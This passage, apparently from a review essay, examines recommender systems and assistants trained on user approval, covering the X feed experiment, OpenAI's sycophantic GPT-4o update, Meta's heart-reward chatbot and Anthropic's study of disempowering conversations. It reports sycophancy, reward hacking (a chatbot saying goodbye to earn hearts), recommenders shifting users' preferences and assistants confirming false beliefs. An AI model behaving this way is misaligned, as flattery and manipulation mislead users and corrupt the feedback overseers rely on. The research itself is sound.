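Luo and colleagues also consider whether the reminders affected users directly rather than by improving the recommendations. If the reminders had merely been novel or persuasive, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminder videos. If they had acted as advertisements for celebrities, people should have become more willing to watch celebrity-related videos when offered them. But people watched a larger share of what the feed recommended in nearly every category, and the increase had no clear link to how closely a category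 was related to celebrities. They take this as a sign that the recommender was choosing better videos within each category. They can't rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform in general, though live-stream viewing should probably have risen too in that case.

Habit is harder to rule out, because someone who stays up late for a week may go on doing so. Luo and colleagues argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns and wouldn't reshape the feed across 38 categories. Their argument is reasonable for the contents of the feed but weaker for late-night use. That stayed high for longer than total use did, so both the recommender and its users may have changed.

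The model also predicts larger effects where the recommender's estimates were less accurate or less certain. Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by how many celebrity videos their feeds had contained before the campaign. The share of such videos rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the second- and third-highest groups, by 0.6% in the two lowest and not at all in the highest. They suggest that the recommender's estimates were already accurate for the highest group and certain for the lowest two. But the differences between groups aren't statistically significant, and a neglected taste for celebrity videos would be easiest to miss in users who rarely see them.

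This comparison is the study's closest evidence about confidence, but it infers confidence from past recommendations. Luo and colleagues had no record of how sure the recommender was, and the platform didn't tell them the size of the bonus. A sharper test would show everyone the reminders but keep the responses of a random half of people out of the training data. If the rise in use lasted only among people whose responses trained the recommender, habit couldn't explain why it lasted.

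### What counts as a correction

Luo and colleagues describe the change as correcting a bias and bringing recommendations closer to users' true preferences. In their model, a true preference is the mix of videos that makes people watch the most, so their claim is about behaviour. The recommender's estimate improved by that standard but got worse by the standard of the campaign, which assumed that people would be better off asleep.

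Nobody asked the users which standard they would choose, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether the users were better off. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, longer visits can mean either that a feed has become more valuable or that it has become harder to stop using. Extra viewing at three in the morning suggests the second, though someone who works night shifts may have valued the better videos.

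The case also matters for deference, because people were using the campaign to try to change what a system was doing. The reminders were meant to get viewers to stop watching, but the training data recorded only that they had watched, so the attempt to reduce late-night viewing became evidence for recommending more.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The sleep-reminder model treats tastes as fixed and tests whether the recommender identified them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether a feed can change people's opinions. In summer 2023 they recruited American users of X through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. X let users switch between the two feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. The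 main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The study was therefore two experiments, one that turned the algorithm off for the first group and one that turned it on for the second. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept their original feed.

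| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed political activists | +2.3 | −0.7 |

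All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant except the one on following activists, which falls just short. None of the effects of turning it off is significant. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. With a shift of that size, a random person who switched would be more conservative than a random person who didn't about 53% of the time. The estimate for turning the algorithm off is close to zero and precise enough to rule out an equal shift the other way.

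Party loyalty and affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one, didn't measurably change in either experiment. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute much of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded what some participants saw in each feed. The algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. When the researchers turned the algorithm on for people, they began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, posts from conservative accounts became 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.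 People still follow these accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so their feeds don't return to what they would have been without it.

No participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist relies on comparing different people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They may care more about controlling what they see and react differently to new material. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits could contribute to it.

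### A changed preference, a changed feed or both

People's stated opinions changed between surveys, but so did the accounts they followed, which changed their feeds. Because both changed at once, the experiment can't show how much the new opinions depend on the new feeds. It would help to remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of the participants and survey everyone again some weeks later.

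An opinion about Ukraine also differs from a preference about what to see on X. The study's closest measure of such a preference is the decision to follow an account, which is behaviour. The survey found no change in well-being, but it didn't establish whether people were glad, on reflection, to have the new accounts in their feeds.

Some of them may have discovered activists they would always have liked. Luo and colleagues interpret their result this way, as existing demand that the platform met, while Gauthier and colleagues emphasise influence. In both studies, though, much the same thing happens: a system shows people something new, they respond to it, and they then see more of that kind of thing. The records don't show whether people had the taste at the start.

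In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), which collects reactions from other researchers, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm shifted opinions by amplifying engaging posts, which changed whom users followed, rather than by persuading users directly. On that view, it could push opinions in another direction in a country where different posts were the most engaging.

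### Experiments that found little effect

Several large experiments found no such change in attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by George Washington University's IDDP, reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. The lack of change in attitudes agrees with the half of the X experiment in which people turned the algorithm off.

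*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes another experiment from the same collaboration, with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics lower for some of these users. Such posts made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That is about the size of the effect on X, but much smaller effects on Facebook remain possible. The Facebook experiment also measured attitudes such as ideological extremity and affective polarization, while the views that changed on X were about current events.

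In the Facebook experiment, users engaged less in total with like-minded posts because they saw fewer of them, but they became more likely to engage with each one they did see. A system that counted only total engagement might lower its estimate of their interest in such posts. The higher rate doesn't prove that their interest grew, though, since the posts they still saw may have been the most engaging ones.

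Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube so that they could change its recommendations. Their paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reports four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in all. In three of them, participants watched a first video and then chose from four recommendations at a time, up to a total of five videos. For some participants, three of the four recommendations shared the political slant of the last video, and for others two did. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at one level.

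The recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small, susceptible group. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), also warns that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

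Another experiment on X did change how people felt about their political opponents. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that this is consistent with the null results because changing a feed's political slant often does little, while changing how much animosity it contains has a measurable effect.

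Most of these null results come from experiments that took something away from people who had used a platform for years, or showed people something new for less than half an hour. By contrast, the part of the X experiment that found an effect added an algorithm for people who had been avoiding it and left it on for seven weeks. But that finding rests on only about 600 people who switched, on one platform in one summer, and it needs replication before anyone generalizes it to other feeds. Together, the experiments give little support to the idea that recommenders rapidly transform people's politics, but they don't rule out small, lasting changes.

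### When predictions come true because people change

If a recommender can change its users even slightly, better predictions are not good evidence that it has learned their existing preferences. Suppose a feed predicts that someone will click on 60% of the political videos it shows, but the person actually clicks on 30%. The error could disappear because the feed lowers its prediction or because its recommendations lead the person to click more often.

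| Month | The feed learns: prediction / click rate | The person changes: prediction / click rate | Error in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% / 30% | 60% / 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 50% / 30% | 60% / 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 40% / 30% | 60% / 50% | 10 points |
| 4 | 30% / 30% | 60% / 60% | 0 points |

An engineer who tracked only the error would see the same steady improvement in both cases. But in the right-hand case, the feed's estimate never changed. It was overconfident in the first month and perfectly calibrated in the fourth because the person's preferences had shifted to match it.

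The click rates differ between the two cases, but a rise from 30% to 60% might also be due to an approaching election. If a randomly chosen comparison group didn't use the feed and stayed at 30%, the feed caused the rise. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the feed had created an interest in politics or helped the person find one.

It also would not show how confident the feed was, because the clicks would be the same whether the 60% was a firm estimate or a vague one. To test confidence, a platform would have to record its predictions and their uncertainty before an experiment, then show the items to a random group regardless of the predictions. The responses would show whether the feed's more confident predictions were more accurate. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

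A system may also have an incentive to change people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences shifted in response to what they saw. One recommender optimized only for the user's next response, another optimized for engagement over a longer period, and a third did the same but with a penalty for shifting preferences in ways the researchers hadn't marked as safe. Engagement here means how much users value what they choose, according to their preferences at the time.

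| Value of what users chose | Next response only | Longer period | Longer period, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but its recommendations had about zero value when judged by users' initial preferences. It had shifted users toward preferences that made their choices less random, which made the users easier to serve. The recommender that optimized only for the next response shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less.

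Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would benefit the recommender, and they point out that nobody had measured how often harmful shifts happen in practice. The simulation therefore shows that the incentive can lead a recommender to shift preferences, but it isn't evidence that platforms have done so. The penalty treats the effect of random recommendations as a person's natural development, so it could also discourage changes that people would welcome.

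### Which version of the person counts

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim for if it can change the preferences it is scored on. In their main example, a feed can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he values each one at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100.

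Suppose that showing Bob no conspiracy videos is worth 0. If he sees ten, his reactions at the time add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, but by his original preferences the total is −1,000. A feed that maximises the total of his reactions at the time will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement have roughly this objective.

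Shortening the feed's planning horizon would protect Bob, because the gain from converting him starts only at the third video. But it would make clickbait worse. A misleading headline gets a click now and erodes trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

Another option is to score everything by Bob's original preferences. The feed would then never show him conspiracy theories. But if Bob had started out believing them, the feed would keep him believing and draw him back if he began to doubt. Scoring everything by his final preferences is worse, since the feed could then convert him without penalty. Carroll and colleagues say this last rule resembles the usual way of training assistants, in which people rate answers after reading them.

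We can't tell from the numbers alone which version of Bob should count. If the conspiracy theories were piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves, the same numbers could describe a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. The most cautious one allows a system to act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this standard is to do nothing.

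They also give an example with an assistant. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Eventually she eats fast food without guilt and is sincerely content. If a researcher asked her after she had lived with the result, she would endorse the assistant's behavior, so it would pass even a test of her considered preference. An answer recorded at the start would reveal the change, but someone would still have to decide which answer the assistant should serve.

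## Records from deployed assistants: training on what users approve

Alice is invented, but companies do train assistants on whether users approve of their answers, and some have published the results. Their records cover products that millions of people use and include details that no outsider could collect. But the companies chose what to publish, usually to explain a failure or present a method. These cases can therefore show how training on approval goes wrong, but not how often it does.

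### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave the details in a longer post on 2 May.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

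OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. The candid answer leads by 0.3 on the primary signal alone. Adding the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.2 reduces that lead to 0.18, so the model still learns to be candid. But if three changes each reduce the lead by 0.12, the flattering answer wins by 0.06, even though each change would have passed a test on its own.

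Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new model with everyone else, and those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will naturally do well on such a test, so the result was weak evidence that users were better off.

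Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which wasn't on the list of things to look for. No test required for launch measured sycophancy either, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive numbers and launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

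OpenAI may have been overconfident about what users wanted, but we can only infer this from its decision to launch, and the evidence doesn't measure the model's own confidence. The company treated approval in a small test as strong enough evidence to override testers who had noticed a problem. That looks like a mistake in hindsight, but testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI describes only the launch where the testers were right, so we can't tell how much weight their doubts deserved at the time.

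OpenAI corrected the error quickly. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and started restoring the previous version the next day. The lesson is similar to the one from replies on X, that one easily counted reaction can mislead a company that has other evidence. It doesn't follow that companies should ignore what users think, since user feedback helped reveal the problem.

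The company also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. It promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not explain in either post how it would measure this.

### The protests when GPT-4o disappeared

Four months later, OpenAI made what looks like the opposite mistake. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that users complained the new model was colder and harsher, and that one compared it to an "overworked secretary". In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that others announced they had cancelled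 their subscriptions.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who conceded that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of the old model's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

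The evidence that users had wanted sycophancy all along is mixed. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so people were defending a version that the company considered more balanced. According to OpenAI, they liked its warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model. Warmth is not the same as unwarranted agreement, but the two can be hard to separate in practice, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style.

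Some of the anger may also have been about losing something familiar. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6, a much later model, users again mourned it and called its replacement inferior. If people protest whenever a model is retired, their protests are weaker evidence that GPT-4o was special.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026 because, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. But OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so the figure leaves out anyone who would have chosen it for free. It also doesn't show how much the model mattered to those who did choose it. Some of them were still campaigning to save it in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*,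 2026), and one proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights so that others could run it.

These users had used the model for more than a year, so their support is closer to a considered preference than a thumbs-up is. But someone who has come to depend on an assistant may also endorse it sincerely, as Alice did. Fortune reports that OpenAI's newer models have guardrails that discourage the kinds of relationships some people had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI overrode what those users said they wanted because it believed something else was better for them. OpenAI may be right, but its belief is also a guess about what people want, and the usage figures can't confirm it.

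In both episodes OpenAI was choosing a default personality for a large and varied group. It acknowledged in April that one default can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. An average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or of benchmark scores, hides a minority with strong feelings. OpenAI has since offered a choice of styles, and it still adjusts the default in response to users. In its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, it attributes changes in tone and conversational flow directly to user feedback, but doesn't specify whether that feedback was used as a reward in training.

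### Meta's predictor of heart reactions

Meta has published a case with more numbers. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a response and choose a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart, then training the chatbot to score well on it.

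They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be active in their second week. People who already enjoy the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. To give the reward model enough positive examples, Han and colleagues trained it on a million conversations in which hearts made up 10% of the labels. Every response without a heart counted as a zero, so the model had no way to distinguish an unhearted answer that annoyed the user from one that solved their problem.

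The predictor did well on the usual tests. It scored a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with live reaction rates. Its calibration is harder to judge. The average score for the baseline chatbot was about 2.2%, roughly 22 times the live rate, presumably because hearts were much more common in the training data. Rescaling the scores would fix this overestimate, as with the inflated feed. Han and colleagues say the calibration curves looked reasonable but don't show them.

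The team then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight of this score, and randomly assigned users to them.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted score for hearts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on harmful prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
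| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because users were assigned at random, we can be fairly sure that the training caused the extra hearts. The predictor also stayed accurate about hearts while the chatbot was being trained to score higher on it. The predictor's average score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, and these differences are within the margin of error.

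But the chatbot had also learned to say goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one example, the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye to a user who had typed only gibberish and "ok". Per million responses, this version received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and produced about 20,800 more responses containing "bye". Some of those goodbyes were surely appropriate, but it is hard to believe that users wanted so many more.

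Even in this version, about 99.9% of responses got no heart. The experiment doesn't show what people thought of those responses, although the training changed them too. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could easily have favoured a warm answer over a correct one.

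The drop in helpfulness is also a prediction, made by a second reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements. Han and colleagues describe the largest drop as 16%, but percentages aren't meaningful for these scores because only the differences between them matter. Converted to a probability, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but it applies to a typical response, while the extra hearts went to about one response in 3,600.

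Han and colleagues say they don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself, but they conclude that hearts are "a solid proxy" for it. Their experiment counted hearts and didn't ask people which chatbot they preferred, so it doesn't test that conclusion. Their system is the clearest deployed example of one that was accurate about a signal but wasn't shown to be accurate about a preference. Its designers saw the problem and favoured the version with the smaller weight.

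### Why thumbs-ups discourage questions

Meta published a more detailed account of a different product in March 2026. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, which the team measured by how many people used the characters and how much. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of responses. The team also built models to predict whether users would, for example, give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation.

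Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed a clarifying question rather than to the question itself, so the model favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The researchers compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI had reported.

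The problem with questions matters for deference because it can lead an assistant to guess what users mean instead of asking them. Suppose guessing produces a correct answer 60% of the time, asking first produces one 95% of the time, and one in twenty correct answers gets a thumbs-up. Guessing then gets a thumbs-up 3% of the time. Asking first leads to one 4.75% of the time, but it goes to the answer that follows the question, and the question itself gets almost none. If training scores each response separately, as it did here, the assistant learns to guess even though users prefer the result of asking. It could do so without being overconfident, because guessing is rewarded more than asking.

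The team calls the study behind this finding small-scale, and the published account doesn't include figures for how strong the bias was. Meta now uses the predictions only as an extra score, alongside the annotators' preferences, when it selects training examples.

The twelfth version showed that those preferences can also mislead. The reward model for user traffic scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. The reward model for internal testers' traffic scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long live test, the number of people engaging barely changed, but they engaged 2.9% less.

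Nie and colleagues explain that the training had pushed the chatbot toward responses about which the reward model had little reliable information. This resembles the maximization bias in advertising. The disagreement between the two reward models was a warning, much as the difference between two copies of an advertising model reveals noise in its scores. The team now keeps the win rate below 65% and aims for 60%. This limit is sensible, but it is based mainly on one failure and doesn't identify which scores are unreliable.

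The reward models' predictions didn't warrant high confidence. The team regularly collected new comparisons from annotators who chatted with the characters live. Before retraining on a new batch, the latest reward model picked the preferred response only 50% to 55% of the time, close to chance. After retraining, its accuracy on that batch was 61% to 67%. The annotators also disagreed with one another, which limits how accurate any single prediction can be. Nie and colleagues don't report whether the reward models' stated probabilities reflected this uncertainty.

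The twelfth version was judged a failure because engagement fell. If its flaws had made people chat for longer, it would have passed the same test.

### Conversations that could lead people astray

Meta and OpenAI mostly looked at what happens when user approval is used in training. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and another research group, asked which conversations users approve of. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025, looking for disempowerment, which they define as a person ending up with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

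A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the study mainly rates the potential for it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | How often severe cases occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
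| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic reported that mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to the assistant, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

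Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small version of Claude screened out conversations that had little to do with the question, such as routine coding, and a larger one rated the remaining 110,000. To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The larger model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. Fifty conversations are also too few to establish how often something rare occurs. Severe reality distortion made up only about 1% of the conversations that passed the screening, so wrongly flagging one in a hundred as severe would be enough to produce the entire result. In a separate check, the screening missed about 12% of conversations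 with moderate or severe signs, which would make the rates too low. The rates are best treated as rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading them as precise estimates.

The study also contains some evidence of overconfidence in what an assistant tells people. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with something the user already believed, and next most often through false precision, meaning exact or certain claims about things it couldn't know. The most common subject of these distortions was what another person was thinking or feeling. In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send, told them how many hours to wait and estimated the probability of success. Those estimates depended on what someone outside the conversation wanted. Nobody compared them with what happened, so the study doesn't measure calibration. Its evidence of overconfidence is that Claude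 made these claims without evidence to support them.

### Approval before and after people act

To learn how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, which contained more than 500,000 conversations that people had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The comparison combines moderate and severe cases, so it doesn't show how people rated the severe ones alone.

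One interpretation is that people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and their decisions made for them, even when it is bad for them. But an exchange with the potential for harm may not cause any. Someone who asks for help with a letter to an estranged brother, gets a good draft and sends it unchanged has handed over a personal decision and may be right to be grateful. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may want to defer to the assistant in some cases.

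The study also has no comparison group. The pattern held across topics, so topic doesn't explain it, but the study can't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question. That requires controlled experiments in which people see both flattering and candid answers.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations in which users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them or adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average when users had acted against their values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then written back that they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false.

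Anthropic presents this as a gap between how people see these exchanges at the time and how they experience them afterwards. That is plausible, but the study didn't follow the same people over time, and the way it identified these cases explains part of the result. It treated regret as one of the main signs that someone had acted against their values, and people who express regret are likely to give low ratings. Its signs that someone had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to give high ratings. The evidence is weaker still for value judgements, where ratings also fell, because the researchers found no clear examples to check their classifier against.

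The cases of false belief still show why approval can't always correct an assistant. If an assistant has convinced someone that a colleague is spying on them, that person's thumbs-up depends on a belief the assistant helped create, so it isn't independent evidence. A system that learns from it will become more confident without good reason.

The people who rate conversations may also be unusual. Anthropic notes that users tend to rate exchanges that stand out as very good or very bad. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. New models could explain the rise, but so could a change in who gave ratings or a greater willingness among users to discuss personal problems.

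High ratings need not lead directly to worse training, because companies combine them with other signals. To test this, Sharma and colleagues used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the groups grew. The reward model therefore neither favoured such replies, as users' ratings appear to, nor selected against them. The conversations were artificial and the model that graded the replies for disempowerment was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

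## Experiments and preference data: do people want agreement?

Claude's users gave thumbs-ups to potentially disempowering conversations, which suggests that people may want agreement. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to an assistant that agrees with them or one that doesn't. The question is whether a system is wrong to infer from people's approval that they want agreement. The studies described here measured how often assistants agree, how people react and which answers raters choose. None measured how confident an assistant was in that inference, so they can show overconfidence only through behaviour.

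### How often assistants take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The study used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The human answers to the advice requests came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists. Another language model labelled whether each reply endorsed what the person had done or planned to do.

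Their summary reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The preprint of the same name by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the underlying counts for the requests for advice. Among replies that took a clear side, humans endorsed the action in 39% and the models, on average, in 87%. The gap is 48 points, and the models endorsed actions more than twice as often. The Decoder also interprets the published chart in percentage points, with individual models 38 to 55 points above the human figure.

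Most replies took no clear side, though. Of all replies, humans endorsed the action in 12% and criticised it in 19%, while the average model endorsed it in 25% and criticised it in 3%. So the models differed from humans at least as much in how rarely they criticised the action as in how often they endorsed it.

On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose top comment blamed the poster, so the human rate was zero by design. A second group of readers would probably have excused some of the posters too. The finding held when the researchers used paid crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions on which they took a clear side. These tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

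### What an agreeable assistant does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes where Reddit users had decided the poster was in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got the agreeable assistant differed from those who got the disapproving one. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

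| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who got replies from the agreeable assistant became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or change, and they had a higher opinion of the assistant. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those with the disapproving assistant apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the agreeable one. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no measurable difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply.

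In the live experiment, the comparison assistant was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Preferring a supportive assistant to this one doesn't show that people prefer flattery to candour. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that when they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval.

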